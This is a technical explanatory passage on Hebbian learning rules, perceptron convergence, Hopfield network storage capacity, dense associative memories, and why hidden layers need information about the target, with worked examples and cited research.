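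An active input's connection strengthens if the output is above a threshold and weakens if the output is positive but below it. The threshold is the recent average of the squared output, so it rises as the neuron becomes more active, which stops runaway growth. Input patterns in effect compete for the neuron, because a pattern that drives it strongly raises the threshold, and the neuron's responses to weaker patterns then fall below it.

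In the original example, with inputs of ±2 and ±1, a neuron that replaces negative sums with zero and starts with weights (0.6, 0.8) ends with weights (1, 2). It outputs 4 for the pair (2, 1) and zero for the other three pairs. The average squared output is 16 ÷ 4 = 4, so the threshold equals the response and learning stops. The larger weight on x₂ exactly offsets its smaller size. A readout of this neuron gets the label right in three of the four cases, compared with half for Oja's rule, but that is a by-product of selecting a single pattern. With other starting weights, the neuron would select a different pattern.

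De Brito and Gerstner (2024), in *Learning what matters*, showed that for a neuron of this kind, the rule maximises the average cube of the output after dividing the output by its root mean square. The division removes the advantage of inputs that are merely large or strongly correlated, so only the shape of the distribution matters. The inputs must still average zero, because a large mean could otherwise dominate.

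They tested this on a neuron with 60 inputs. Twenty carried a shared sparse signal, 20 carried a shared bell-curve signal with a standard deviation 1.2 times as large, and 20 carried independent noise. Oja's rule learned the larger signal, and the sliding threshold learned the sparse one. A variant of Oja's rule with the squared output in its Hebbian term still learned the larger signal, so nonlinearity alone was not enough to find the sparse one. The weakening term also has to be proportional to input × output, as it is in the sliding-threshold rule, because that cancels the effect of ordinary correlations. Oja's weakening term is proportional to the weight, so it controls the weight vector's length without changing its direction.

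### Edge detectors from natural images

Many neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to an edge at a particular place and angle. The pattern of light and dark that best drives such a neuron is its receptive field. Natural images are full of smooth surfaces with occasional sharp boundaries, so edges are sparse features, meaning that the output of an edge detector is usually near zero and sometimes large.

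Brito and Gerstner trained model neurons on whitened 16 by 16 pixel patches of natural images. They tried ten linear and nonlinear functions in the Hebbian rule, and seven produced localised edge detectors. Reversing the sign of any of those seven produced random-looking patterns. Single neurons mostly learned horizontal or vertical edges. With anti-Hebbian inhibition between neurons, the edge detectors in a layer of 50 neurons spread over different positions, and those in a layer of 1,000 covered a wide range of positions, angles and lengths.

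Learning localised detectors depended partly on whitening the images. When the researchers whitened them only approximately, small networks learned broad patterns that covered most of the patch, similar to principal components. Localised detectors appeared only in the network of 1,000 neurons, where competition pushed neurons away from the dominant patterns. The sliding threshold reduces this dependence on whitening. De Brito and Gerstner trained 64 spiking neurons on unwhitened natural images, using a rule based on spike timing that behaves like the sliding threshold. The neurons developed localised receptive fields even without inhibition between them. When they replaced the rule's weakening term with one like Oja's, every neuron learned a pattern that covered the whole patch.

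These results explain how the visual cortex could learn edge detectors without a teacher. They are weaker evidence about which learning rule the cortex uses, because many rules produce the same detectors. Brito and Gerstner found that network size and image preprocessing affected the receptive fields more than the choice of nonlinear function did.

### A comparison with backpropagation on MNIST and CIFAR-10

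Edge detectors are not necessarily good features for classification just because they resemble what the visual cortex uses. *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2018) compared a network with a competitive Hebbian layer to one trained with backpropagation. Both networks had one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons, each connected to every pixel.

For each training image, the fast version of their algorithm ranks the hidden neurons by how strongly the image drives them. The top neuron's weights move toward the image. The weights of one lower-ranked neuron, such as the second, move away from it by a smaller amount, 0.4 times as much on MNIST and 0.3 times on CIFAR-10. The other neurons do not change. A term that generalises Oja's keeps the weights bounded. After 100 passes through the images, the researchers trained a readout on the hidden layer. The other network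 learned both layers by backpropagation. These were the test accuracies:

| Hidden layer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive Hebbian learning | 98.48% | 50.75% |
| Backpropagation | about 98.5% | 55.26% |

The Hebbian neurons learned recognisable parts of digits, such as slanted lines and corners. The anti-Hebbian step also gave them large negative weights where ink was absent. At the edges of the MNIST images, where pixels are almost always blank, the Hebbian weights were close to zero, whereas backpropagation left large weights there.

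The tie on MNIST is less impressive than it seems, because the experiment had no random-weights control. The random layer that Illing and colleagues tested did about as well as the Hebbian layer on MNIST and slightly better on CIFAR-10. It was larger and connected differently, so the comparison is rough, but it leaves unclear how much of the Hebbian score came from learning. The readout's design also helped. Krotov and Hopfield raised the hidden activities to a power before the readout, which emphasises the strongest responses, and tuned that power for the Hebbian layer. On MNIST, a power of about 4.5 gave the lowest error.

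The 2018 abstract described performance as comparable to that of networks trained by backpropagation. The journal version, *Unsupervised learning by competing hidden units* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2019), added "on simple tasks". That qualification is fair, since the Hebbian layer already trailed backpropagation by 4.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

The rule is also less local than its formula suggests. Each neuron's change depends on its rank among all 2,000, so some signal has to carry the result of the competition to its synapses. Krotov and Hopfield proposed inhibition throughout the layer as this signal. *Neuromodulation via Krotov-Hopfield Improves Accuracy and Robustness of RBMs* (2025) instead interprets the ranking as a chemical signal that reaches neurons without direct connections between them. The paper applies the rule to restricted Boltzmann machines, two-layer networks that learn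 the probability distribution of their inputs. Other researchers have trained deeper networks by replacing the strict ranking with soft competition, in which every neuron learns in proportion to its share of the activity.

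## Storing associations: correlation against error correction

No label reaches a purely Hebbian neuron. The simplest remedy is to hold the output neuron at the correct answer while it learns, which researchers call clamping. The plain rule then becomes

change in weight = η × input × target

The rule still multiplies two activities, as Hebb's does, but the target now acts as a teaching signal. In a single layer, each output neuron has its own target and learns independently, so studying one neuron is enough to show what the rule can store.

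### Signal and crosstalk

Suppose the weights start at zero, η is 1 and each pattern appears once. Each weight ends up as the sum, over all patterns, of input × target. When one of the stored inputs appears again, the neuron's sum is

target × squared length of the input + crosstalk

The squared length of an input is the sum of its squared entries. The crosstalk comes from the other stored patterns, each of which adds its own target times the dot product of its input with the current input. The dot product is the sum of the two inputs' entry-by-entry products.

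If the inputs are orthogonal, meaning that every dot product between them is zero, there is no crosstalk and storage is exact. For example, storing (1, 1) with a target of 3 and (1, −1) with a target of −2 gives the weights 3 × (1, 1) − 2 × (1, −1) = (1, 5). The two inputs then give sums of 6 and −4, and dividing these by each input's squared length, 2, recovers the targets 3 and −2. A neuron with N inputs can store at most N orthogonal patterns.

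Yes-or-no targets of 1 and −1 are less demanding because only the sign of the sum has to be right. Baldi and Sadowski proved that, for patterns of equal length, Hebb's clamped rule learns the whole set from any starting weights if and only if every row of a particular table has a positive sum. The table lists the cosines of the angles between all the patterns after each input is multiplied by its target. A cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In each row, the pattern's cosine of 1 with itself is the signal, and the other entries are crosstalk. For patterns of unequal length, dot products replace the cosines.

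Random patterns are close enough to orthogonal for the rule to learn them reliably only when there are far fewer patterns than inputs. Baldi and Sadowski's limit, as many patterns as inputs, is too optimistic. With N inputs, the cosine between two random patterns is typically only about 1/√N, but the crosstalk affecting each pattern is a sum over all the others. With N patterns, that sum is typically as large as the signal, and it reverses the answer for about 16% of the patterns. With a tenth as many patterns, it reverses the answer for about 0.08% of them.

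### Four patterns that defeat Hebb's rule

Similar inputs cause more trouble than random ones. For example, if three similar inputs have a target of 1 and a fourth has a target of −1, Hebb's rule gives weights of (4, 1) + (4, 2) + (4, 3) − (4, −3) = (8, 9).

| Input | Target | Sum with Hebb's weights (8, 9) | Sum after one correction (4, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 1 | 41 | 28 |
| (4, 2) | 1 | 50 | 40 |
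| (4, 3) | 1 | 59 | 52 |
| (4, −3) | −1 | 5 | −20 |

The last input gets the wrong sign because its signal is −25 and the other three patterns add crosstalk of 13 + 10 + 7 = 30. Weights of (0, 1) would classify all four correctly. Training longer doesn't help, since the weights after ten passes are (80, 90), which give the same answers.

The perceptron rule replaces the target in Hebb's rule with target − output, where the output is the sign of the weighted sum, so the weights don't change when the output is correct. Starting from Hebb's weights with η = ½, the rule makes no change for the first three inputs and subtracts (4, −3) from the weights for the fourth. The new weights, (4, 12), give the correct output for all four inputs.

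Melchior and Wiskott (2019), in *Hebbian-Descent*, describe this kind of error correction as the difference between two Hebbian steps. One adds input × target and the other subtracts input × output, where the output is what the neuron already produces, so the neuron learns only the missing part of the association.

Subtracting each input's mean would also have made Hebb's rule work here, because the first input is always 4 and carries no information. This does not always work, however. Melchior and Wiskott subtracted the means in a task with two inputs and two outputs, where one of three input-output pairs appeared twice. Hebb's rule got only the repeated pair right, while their error-correcting rule learned all three.

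### The perceptron convergence theorem

The repair in the example was guaranteed. If any weights classify every training pattern correctly, the perceptron rule finds such weights after a finite number of corrections. The proof for weights that start at zero and η = ½ has four steps.

1. Pick weights of length 1 that classify everything correctly. The margin is the smallest distance of any of their sums from zero. For (0, 1) in the example, it is 1.
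2. Each correction adds target × input, which moves the learned weights at least one margin further in the direction of the correct ones. After k corrections, they have moved at least k × margin that way.
3. The rule makes a correction only when the current sum is zero or has the wrong sign, so what it adds never points the same way as the current weights. The squared length of the weights therefore grows by at most R² each time, where R is the length of the longest input.
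4. The weights cannot reach further in one direction than their total length, so k × margin is at most √k × R. Therefore k is at most (R ÷ margin)².

In the example R is 5, so there can be at most 25 corrections. Going through the inputs in order takes only two corrections, which move the weights from (0, 0) to (4, 1) and then to (0, 4).

The theorem applies only to linearly separable problems, which a weighted sum can solve. Most problems are not separable. Baldi and Sadowski cite a bound under which, with ten on-off inputs, at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible yes-or-no functions are. On small complete problems, Hebb's rule can learn everything a single neuron can. With three on-off inputs, their clamped Hebbian neuron learned 104 of the 256 functions, all the separable ones. Error correction matters when the training patterns cover the possibilities unevenly, as they did in the four-pattern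 example.

### Hopfield networks

A network can also associate a pattern with itself, so that part of it brings back the whole. John Hopfield's 1982 network, which contributed to his share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, does this with a single layer in which every neuron connects to every other. Each neuron is either 1 or −1. Storing a pattern means clamping the whole network to it and applying Hebb's rule once:

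change in weight = (1/N) × activity of one neuron × activity of the other

Here N is the number of neurons. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a partial or damaged version of it and updates its neurons one at a time, setting each to the sign of its weighted sum.

Hopfield showed that this process must come to rest, using a quantity he called the energy:

energy = −(sum over all pairs of neurons of weight × activity × activity)

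If a neuron's activity disagrees with the sign of its sum, flipping it lowers the energy by twice the size of the sum. If it agrees, the neuron stays as it is. Every flip lowers the energy and the network has a finite number of states, so the flipping eventually stops. The proof depends on each pair of neurons having the same weight in both directions, which is rare in brains. It also depends on updating one neuron at a time, since a network that updates all its neurons at once can alternate between two states forever.

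A network of five neurons can store the pattern (1, 1, 1, −1, −1), leaving out the factor 1/N for simplicity. A cue with the last neuron wrong, (1, 1, 1, −1, 1), has an energy of −2. The last neuron's sum is −4, so it flips, and the energy drops to −10. Every neuron now has the same sign as its sum, and the pattern is complete. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) reports that a network of 400 neurons storing 18 random patterns recovered one of them exactly after 28% of its values were flipped.

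Some resting states are false memories. Reversing every neuron's state leaves the energy unchanged, so the mirror image of each stored pattern is as stable as the pattern itself. A majority vote among three stored patterns can also be stable, though its energy is higher than theirs. The rule lowers the energy of the patterns it stores but has no step that finds and removes false memories.

### Where the 0.138 comes from

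Suppose the network holds αN random patterns, so α is the number of patterns per neuron. When the network is set exactly to one of these patterns, each neuron receives a signal of size 1 in the correct direction, plus crosstalk that is normally distributed with a variance of about α. At α = 0.138, crosstalk outweighs the signal in about 0.4% of neurons.

These few errors can cause more, because each wrong neuron disturbs the others. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky worked out in 1985 where this process ends. Dehghani's version of their argument, for updates without random noise, is roughly as follows.

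1. Let m be the overlap between the resting state and the stored pattern, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The signal at each neuron is then m instead of 1.
2. The errors make the crosstalk stronger, so its variance is αr, where r is greater than 1.
3. A neuron is right unless crosstalk outweighs the signal. This gives m = erf(x), where x = m/√(2αr) compares signal with crosstalk. The function erf(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies within x√2 standard deviations of its centre.
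4. The size of r depends on how many neurons are so close to their tipping point that a slight change in input would flip them. Putting this into the equation for m leaves one condition:

√(2α) = erf(x)/x − (2/√π) × e^(−x²)

The right-hand side peaks at about 0.525, when x is about 1.51. A resting state close to the stored pattern therefore exists only if α is at most 0.525²/2, or about 0.138. At that limit, m is 0.967, so about 1.6% of the neurons are wrong. When α is higher, the network still comes to rest, but no longer near the stored patterns.

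The calculation assumes a very large network and independent random patterns in which 1 and −1 are equally likely. It also uses a simplifying assumption from the physics of disordered magnets, but relaxing it changes the result only slightly. *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking* gives a refined value of 0.1382, and Tyulmankov (2024), in *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*, cites 0.144.

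Stricter standards lower the capacity. If one given pattern must be free of errors, the limit is N/(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. If every stored pattern must be exactly recoverable, the limit is N/(4 ln N), according to *Bias-Induced Crossover in Absolute Capacity of Dense Associative Memory* (2026).

### The best possible weights

Hebb's rule is only one way to choose the weights. In 1988, the physicist Elizabeth Gardner found that the best possible weights could hold at most 2 random patterns per neuron. *Neural networks* (2023) explains that finding this limit reduces to a problem about a single perceptron. A pattern is stable if each neuron's sum has the right sign, so each neuron has its own classification problem, with the other neurons as inputs and its own activity in each pattern as the target.

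A counting result from 1965 shows why the number is 2. P input patterns with N entries each can be labeled 1 or −1 in 2^P ways. If no N of the patterns are linearly dependent, a weighted sum can produce exactly half of these labelings when P is 2N. With two inputs and four patterns, it can produce 8 of 16. As N grows, the change around this point becomes abrupt, so that almost any labeling is possible when P is below 2N and almost none when P is above it.

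For 1,000 neurons, the formulas give these approximate limits:

| Weights | Standard | Limit | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebb's rule | Recall with about 1.6% of neurons wrong | 0.138N | 138 |
| Hebb's rule | A given pattern exact | N/(2 ln N) | 72 |
| Hebb's rule | All patterns exact | N/(4 ln N) | 36 |
| Best possible | All patterns exact and stable | 2N | 2,000 |

The comparison shows that much of the limit on Hebbian storage comes from the rule and not from the neurons, but it doesn't show that error correction makes a memory 14 times better. Gardner's weights need not be the same in both directions, so Hopfield's energy proof no longer applies. Her patterns are also stable only if the network starts exactly on them. Tyulmankov notes that as α approaches 2, the range of damaged cues that lead back to a pattern shrinks to nothing. A memory that has to repair its cues must therefore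 hold fewer patterns.

A perceptron-like rule can find Gardner's weights, but it needs repeated passes through the patterns, whereas Hebb's rule stores each pattern in one step. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) describes an error-correcting rule by Sigurd Diederich and Manfred Opper that uses only local quantities and updates the weights only for patterns that are not yet stable. Locality is easy to achieve here because a Hopfield network has no hidden neurons, so the pattern being stored specifies every neuron's correct activity.

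### Sparse patterns and dense memories

Another way to reduce crosstalk is to use sparse patterns, in which only a few neurons are active. If each pattern activates 7 of 1,000 neurons at random, two patterns share only 0.05 active neurons on average. *On the capacity of a new model of associative memory* (2014) cites an estimate by Shun'ichi Amari that a network can hold on the order of N²/(log N)² patterns if about log N neurons are active in each.

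Tyulmankov warns that with the unmodified Hebbian rule, a Hopfield network can hold only a fixed number of sparse patterns, however many neurons it has. Most neurons are silent in any given pattern, which makes the patterns strongly correlated. To gain capacity from sparsity, both the learning rule and the way neurons respond during recall must account for the low average activity. Each sparse pattern also holds less information, about 57 bits with 7 active neurons in 1,000, compared with 1,000 bits when every neuron is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so sparsity increases the number of patterns much more than the total information stored.

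Dense associative memories change the energy instead. In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, Krotov and Hopfield (2016) raised the dot product of the network's state with each stored pattern to a power n, and defined the energy as minus the sum of the results. A power of 2 gives the original Hopfield network. Higher powers give the best-matching pattern more influence relative to the rest. The number of patterns a network of N neurons can hold grows as N to the power n − 1. With 1,000 neurons and a power of 3, their formula for error-free recall gives about 24,000 patterns, compared with 72 for a power of 2.

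A power of 3 requires connections that each join three neurons. There are 166 million such triples among 1,000 neurons, compared with half a million pairs, so each pattern still takes up about 7,000 connections. Hebb's rule extends to this case because the change in a three-way connection can be the product of the three neurons' activities. *Accuracy and capacity of Modern Hopfield networks with synaptic noise* (2025) derives the same growth for such Hebbian weights.

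Three-way connections also let the network compute exclusive-or (XOR), which no single layer of weighted sums can. The XOR of two inputs is 1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. Krotov and Hopfield stored its four cases as patterns in three neurons, two for the inputs and one for the answer. With a power of 2, the four patterns cancel out and every state has the same energy. With a power of 3, the energy is proportional to the product of all three activities, so the answer neuron settles on the correct value.

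Ordinary connections can implement the same memory if the network has a hidden layer with one neuron for each stored pattern. Replacing the power with an exponential function, in a design related to the attention mechanism of language models, makes the capacity grow exponentially with N. *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (2017) proves this and shows that the network can still repair almost as much damage as a standard Hopfield network. The hidden-layer version, however, would need exponentially many hidden neurons to store that many patterns. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) presents a design whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons. Weights of limited precision cannot hold that many unrelated patterns, so the memories in such a network must share parts.

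Even when a memory has high capacity, someone or something must still choose which patterns to store in it. To classify MNIST digits, Krotov and Hopfield treated each image as a partial pattern and its label as the missing part. They used backpropagation to find 2,000 useful patterns instead of storing the training images with Hebb's rule. With a power of 3, the test error was below 1.6%.

### When Hebbian learning reinforces mistakes

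Hebb's rule strengthens whatever response occurs, and clamping guarantees that this is the correct one. In the four-pattern example, the weights (8, 9) gave the pattern (4, −3) a sum of 5 when it should have been negative. If the neuron learns from its own answer of 1, the weights become (12, 6) and the sum rises to 30, which makes the mistake harder to undo.

McClelland (2006), in *How Far Can You Go with Hebbian Learning*, proposed that people sometimes fail to learn for this reason. He began with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure that rapidly forms new memories. Patients can still learn some facts slowly, but many laboratory tasks require them to guess before they see the answer. If making a wrong guess strengthens it, this strengthening may cancel out the benefit of seeing the answer.

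A 1993 experiment with a patient known as KC supports this. He learned answers to joke definitions, such as "parakeet" for "a talkative featherbrain". For some definitions, he already had a wrong answer in mind. When he saw these once per session, he learned 67% of them if he only studied the answers, but made no progress if he had to guess first.

McClelland and colleagues found a similar effect in another patient, VC, whose task was to complete phrases with unlikely words, such as "medicine cures" with "hiccups". After eight presentations, VC gave the intended word for 45% of the phrases he had only studied and 15% of those he had first completed himself. He gave it for 5% of the phrases he had not studied, which was not reliably different from the 15%.

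This evidence comes from single patients, and an earlier study by Stephan Hamann and Larry Squire found a much smaller effect. People with intact memory usually do no worse when they guess first. McClelland argues that this is because their hippocampus often supplies the right answer, which is then strengthened.

His other test case was the difficulty many Japanese adults have in telling the English sounds *r* and *l* apart. If both sounds evoke the same percept, Hebbian learning should strengthen that percept whenever either sound is heard. Exaggerating the difference until listeners hear two sounds, and then gradually reducing it, should let Hebbian learning strengthen two separate percepts, even if nobody tells the listeners which answers are right.

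McClelland and colleagues trained groups of eight adults with pairs such as "rock" and "lock". Without feedback, the results were what a Hebbian account predicts. All eight adults who started with exaggerated sounds improved within three 20-minute sessions, while those who heard only the normal difference improved no more than untrained people.

The researchers then repeated the experiment and told listeners after each answer whether it was right. Both groups now learned, and those who heard the normal difference from the start learned fastest. Their learning also carried over to a word pair they had not practised. A purely Hebbian rule cannot explain this effect of feedback. Feedback may have worked partly by keeping people attentive, but McClelland thought this was unlikely to be the whole explanation.

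He considered two ways to add feedback to a Hebbian model. The feedback could multiply the Hebbian change, making it larger after a right answer and smaller or negative after a wrong one. Or it could activate the neuron for the correct response before the Hebbian change, which amounts to clamping. Simulations with either method fitted the results fairly well, so the experiments could not show which one, if either, the brain uses.

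## Why hidden layers need information about the target

Clamping requires a correct activity for every neuron, but training data do not provide one for hidden neurons. A network can still combine purely Hebbian hidden layers with a readout that learns from labels. Suppose one such network learns to recognise the animal in a photograph, and another learns from the same photographs to recognise whether the scene is indoors. The labels never reach the hidden weights, so if both networks start with the same weights and see the photographs in the same order, their hidden layers end up identical. Different starting weights may lead to different hidden layers, but the differences would not depend on the task.

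In a linear network whose only hidden neuron is the one with inputs x₁ = ±2 and x₂ = ±1, Oja's rule can bring the hidden weights to (1, 0). Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂ in task A and x₁ − x₂ in task B. The best readout weight is then 1 in both tasks, which gives an output of x₁ and an average error of 0.5. The slope of the error with respect to the second hidden weight is the average of (output − target) × readout weight × x₂. This is −1 in task A and +1 in task B, so gradient descent raises the weight in task A and lowers it in task B. Hidden weights of (1, 1) in task A and (1, −1) in task B would remove the error. The inputs, hidden activities and hidden weights are the same in both tasks, so no formula that uses only those quantities can make both changes.

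### Exclusive-or and uniformly random bits

Exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if two bits differ and −1 if they match, needs a hidden layer. Suppose all four combinations of the bits are equally likely. Two hidden neurons that replace negative sums with zero are enough if their weights are (1, 1) and (−1, −1):

| Bits | Neuron (1, 1) | Neuron (−1, −1) | XOR | First bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
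| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

A readout that subtracts both activities from 1 gives the correct XOR for every input. The same two neurons cannot solve a task in which the label is the first bit, because they are silent for both (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Weights of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) would solve that task but not XOR.

Nothing in the inputs favours either pair of neurons, because the bits are uncorrelated and have the same variance. Oja's rule therefore doesn't turn a neuron's weights toward any particular direction, and they keep roughly the direction they started with.

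A nonlinear Hebbian rule moves the weights, but not toward the label. For any number of random bits and a weight vector of length 1, the average fourth power of the output is 3 − 2 × (sum of the weights' fourth powers). The rule that cubes the output therefore spreads the weights evenly over all the bits, and the same rule with its sign reversed concentrates them on one bit. If the label is the XOR of bits 3 and 17 out of 1,000, neither version can find that pair except by luck, because swapping any two bits leaves the statistics of the inputs unchanged.

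The gradient breaks this symmetry because it depends on the label. Suppose the relevant bits are x₁ and x₂, so the label is −x₁x₂, and a hidden neuron has a positive readout weight. Early in training, while the network's output is close to zero, w₁ changes in proportion to the average of label × x₁ over the inputs that activate the neuron. Since x₁² is 1, this is the average of −x₂. The neuron is active more often when x₂ has the same sign as w₂, so w₁ moves in the direction of −w₂. Likewise, w₂ moves in the direction of −w₁. The difference between the two weights grows, and the neuron comes to respond when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1. The corresponding averages for the other 998 bits are much smaller.

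Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that ordinary training of both layers can learn this task on d bits from roughly d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Methods that learn only a readout on a standard set of fixed features need on the order of d² examples. With 1,000 bits, training both layers would take roughly thousands of examples instead of millions.

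### Small Boolean functions and a false hope

Experiments on very small problems make purely Hebbian hidden layers look better than this. Baldi and Sadowski trained networks of threshold neurons, whose output is either 1 or −1, on yes-or-no functions of a few bits. In the two-layer networks, the hidden layer learned without labels and the output layer learned with clamping. The researchers tried the plain Hebbian rule, Oja's rule and a rule of their own that multiplies the Hebbian change by 1 − weight², so that growth stops near 1 and −1. All three rules gave the same counts:

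| Functions | Total | Learned by one layer | Learned by two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions of two bits | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| All functions of three bits | 256 | 104 | 256 |
| Monotone functions of four bits | 168 | 150 | 168 |

In a monotone function, switching an input from −1 to 1 never switches the output from 1 to −1. A single layer missed only two functions of two bits, XOR and its opposite.

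Baldi and Sadowski ran these simulations to show how easily small cases raise a "false" hope that local rules could replace backpropagation. Three bits have only eight patterns, few enough for a small hidden layer to represent each one differently. The scoring also made success easier, because a function counted as learned if the network succeeded from at least one of several random starts. Finding the successful start means comparing outputs with labels, so the labels helped to choose the hidden layer even though its learning rule never used them. With many bits, successful starts become too rare to rely on.

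Baldi and Sadowski also report that networks of this kind fail on MNIST regardless of the learning rule and settings, but they show no data. That claim is too strong if it means that a network needs target information below the readout to do well. Illing and colleagues got about 98% accuracy even with an untrained random layer.

### The argument that hidden weights miss the optimum

In what Baldi and Sadowski call "deep local learning", only the output layer has access to targets. Each hidden weight can change by any formula, but the formula can use only the weight's current value and the activities of the two units it connects. They argue that such a network usually cannot reach the lowest error its architecture allows.

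1. The slope for a hidden weight is the average, over the training examples, of the receiving neuron's error signal times the sending neuron's activity.
2. The error signal depends on the targets and on the weights above. The sending activity depends on the inputs and on the weights below.
3. At a minimum of the error, even a merely local one, every slope is zero. The hidden weights that achieve this must in most cases depend on the targets.
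4. In deep local learning, the hidden weights depend only on the inputs and on where they started, so in most cases they are not at a minimum.

The argument applies to hidden layers that learn without information about the target, whether or not they use Hebb's product. It applies equally to hidden layers that backpropagation has trained to reproduce unlabelled inputs, if the readout alone then learns from labels.

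This claim is not a theorem, because it holds only "in most cases". Baldi and Sadowski say that their result is correct "at a level that would satisfy a physicist", and they exclude cases such as a single training example, which the top layer can learn over random hidden weights. More generally, if the hidden activities for all the training examples are linearly independent, which requires at least as many hidden neurons as examples, a linear readout can match every target exactly. Once it does, every error signal and every slope is zero, so the hidden weights are optimal for the training data even though they were set without using the targets. The network may still do badly on new examples.

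A zero slope also doesn't guarantee that a network has learned anything. If the target is x₂ and the hidden weights are (1, 0), as in the example where Oja's rule lost the label, the best readout weight is zero. No error signal passes through a readout weight of zero, so every slope is zero even though the network does no better than guessing.

*Learning in the Machine* (2016), on sending errors back through random weights, still concluded that deep local learning "cannot succeed at learning complex functions". A follow-up on symmetry, *Learning in the Machine* (2017), added the qualifier "in any optimal way", and the evidence supports this weaker claim.

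### The learning channel and its capacity

Hidden weights can reach an optimum only if something carries information about the targets back to them. Baldi and Sadowski call this route the learning channel. It could be the forward connections used in reverse or a separate set of connections, and its signal could differ in kind from the forward signal. In a brain, for instance, the forward signal could be electrical and the returning one chemical.

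They define the channel's capacity as the number of bits about the gradient that reach each weight, divided by the number of operations per weight needed to deliver them. A forward pass through the network costs one operation per weight. For a network with four million weights, 5,000 neurons and 32-bit numbers, their formulas give these approximate values for one training example:

| Method | Bits per weight | Operations per weight | Capacity |
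|---|---|---|---|
| Change all weights at random, keep the change if the error falls | 0.00000025 | 1 | 0.00000025 |
| Change each weight in turn and measure the error | 32 | 4,000,000 | 0.000008 |
| Change each neuron's activity in turn and measure the error | 32 | 5,000 | 0.0064 |
| Backpropagation | 32 | 1 | 32 |

The first method gives all four million weights the same single bit of information, better or worse. The second and third recover the full gradient but need thousands or millions of forward passes. Changing activities takes less computation than changing weights because there are fewer neurons than connections, and a neuron's error signal gives the slopes for all its incoming weights. A purely Hebbian hidden layer receives no information about the target.

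Backpropagation ranks best in this comparison partly because the measure counts only information about the gradient. No method can deliver more than the gradient itself, and delivering it takes at least about one operation per weight. Baldi and Sadowski call their estimates rough and allow that other algorithms may scale as well, including one that sends errors back through random weights. The operation counts also assume a digital computer, where reading a weight in the backward direction takes no more work than reading it forward. The comparison does show that crude trial and error becomes impractically slow in large networks, which is a serious problem for any theory in which the brain receives only a single success signal.

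### How wide a fixed hidden layer has to be

A hidden layer that misses the optimum can still be useful, as the random layers on MNIST were. But relying on fixed features requires a wider layer, and parity functions make the required width easy to calculate. The parity of a set of ±1 bits is their product, which is −1 if an odd number of them are −1. XOR is the parity of two bits with the sign reversed. Any two different parities are uncorrelated over uniformly random bits.

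Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives a short proof of how many features are needed when they are chosen before the target is known. The proof covers both random layers and purely Hebbian ones. Error is the average squared difference from the target, and an output that is always zero has an error of 1.

1. A readout on r features can produce only weighted sums of them. At most r uncorrelated functions, each with an average square of 1, are enough to generate all those sums.
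2. The share of a target that the readout can capture is the sum of the target's squared correlations with those r functions. For an error of ε, this share must be 1 − ε.
3. If the possible targets are uncorrelated with one another, the squared correlations of any one function with all of them add up to at most 1.
4. The r functions therefore have a total of at most r to divide among N possible targets, each of which needs 1 − ε on average. So r is at least (1 − ε) × N.

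There are 19,600 ways to choose three bits out of 50, and a fixed layer needs at least 9,800 features to bring the average error over all these parities down to 0.5. A trained layer needs far fewer because it only has to represent one target. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) notes that k + 1 hidden neurons can represent a parity of k bits exactly, so three bits take four neurons. If the target may be any parity of 30 bits, a fixed layer needs more than 500 million features for the same error, while 31 trained neurons could represent any one of them. These bounds apply to squared error. Classification is less demanding because only the sign of the output has to be right.

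Parities are artificial, but the same problem arises with a much simpler target. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) considers a network learning to imitate a single neuron that has unknown weights and replaces negative sums with zero. With normally distributed inputs, gradient descent can learn this easily. A readout on random features can't even approximate it unless the number of features or the size of the readout weights grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *Approximate is Good Enough* (2020) showed that large readout weights cannot make up for too few features.

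### Parities that gradient descent cannot learn

A network that can represent a function may still be unable to learn it, even with backpropagation. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks to output the parity of a randomly chosen subset of their d input bits. Each network had one hidden layer with 10 neurons per input bit, more than enough to represent any such parity. Learning became harder as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance within a reasonable training time.

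The cause is again that different parities are uncorrelated. A guess with one wrong bit is right exactly half the time, the same as a guess with every bit wrong, so accuracy doesn't improve until the guess is exactly right. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that, for every architecture, the part of the gradient that depends on which parity is correct has an average squared size of at most G²/2^d, where d is the number of input bits and G limits how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. For 30 bits, the typical size of that part is at most about G/33,000. Backpropagation computes the gradient correctly and delivers it to every weight, but the gradient contains almost no information about the target. The capacity of the learning channel doesn't capture this, since it measures information about the gradient and not about the task.

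A purely Hebbian hidden layer does not solve the problem, because it would need the 500 million features calculated above. The task itself is not hard, however, since Gaussian elimination, an algebraic method, can identify the subset from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of bits. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that gradient descent on one example at a time can learn parities, and anything else that an efficient algorithm can learn, if the network's initial weights are specially designed to imitate such an algorithm. If each step instead averages the gradient over a very large batch, with a little noise added, no network of practical size can learn random parities efficiently.

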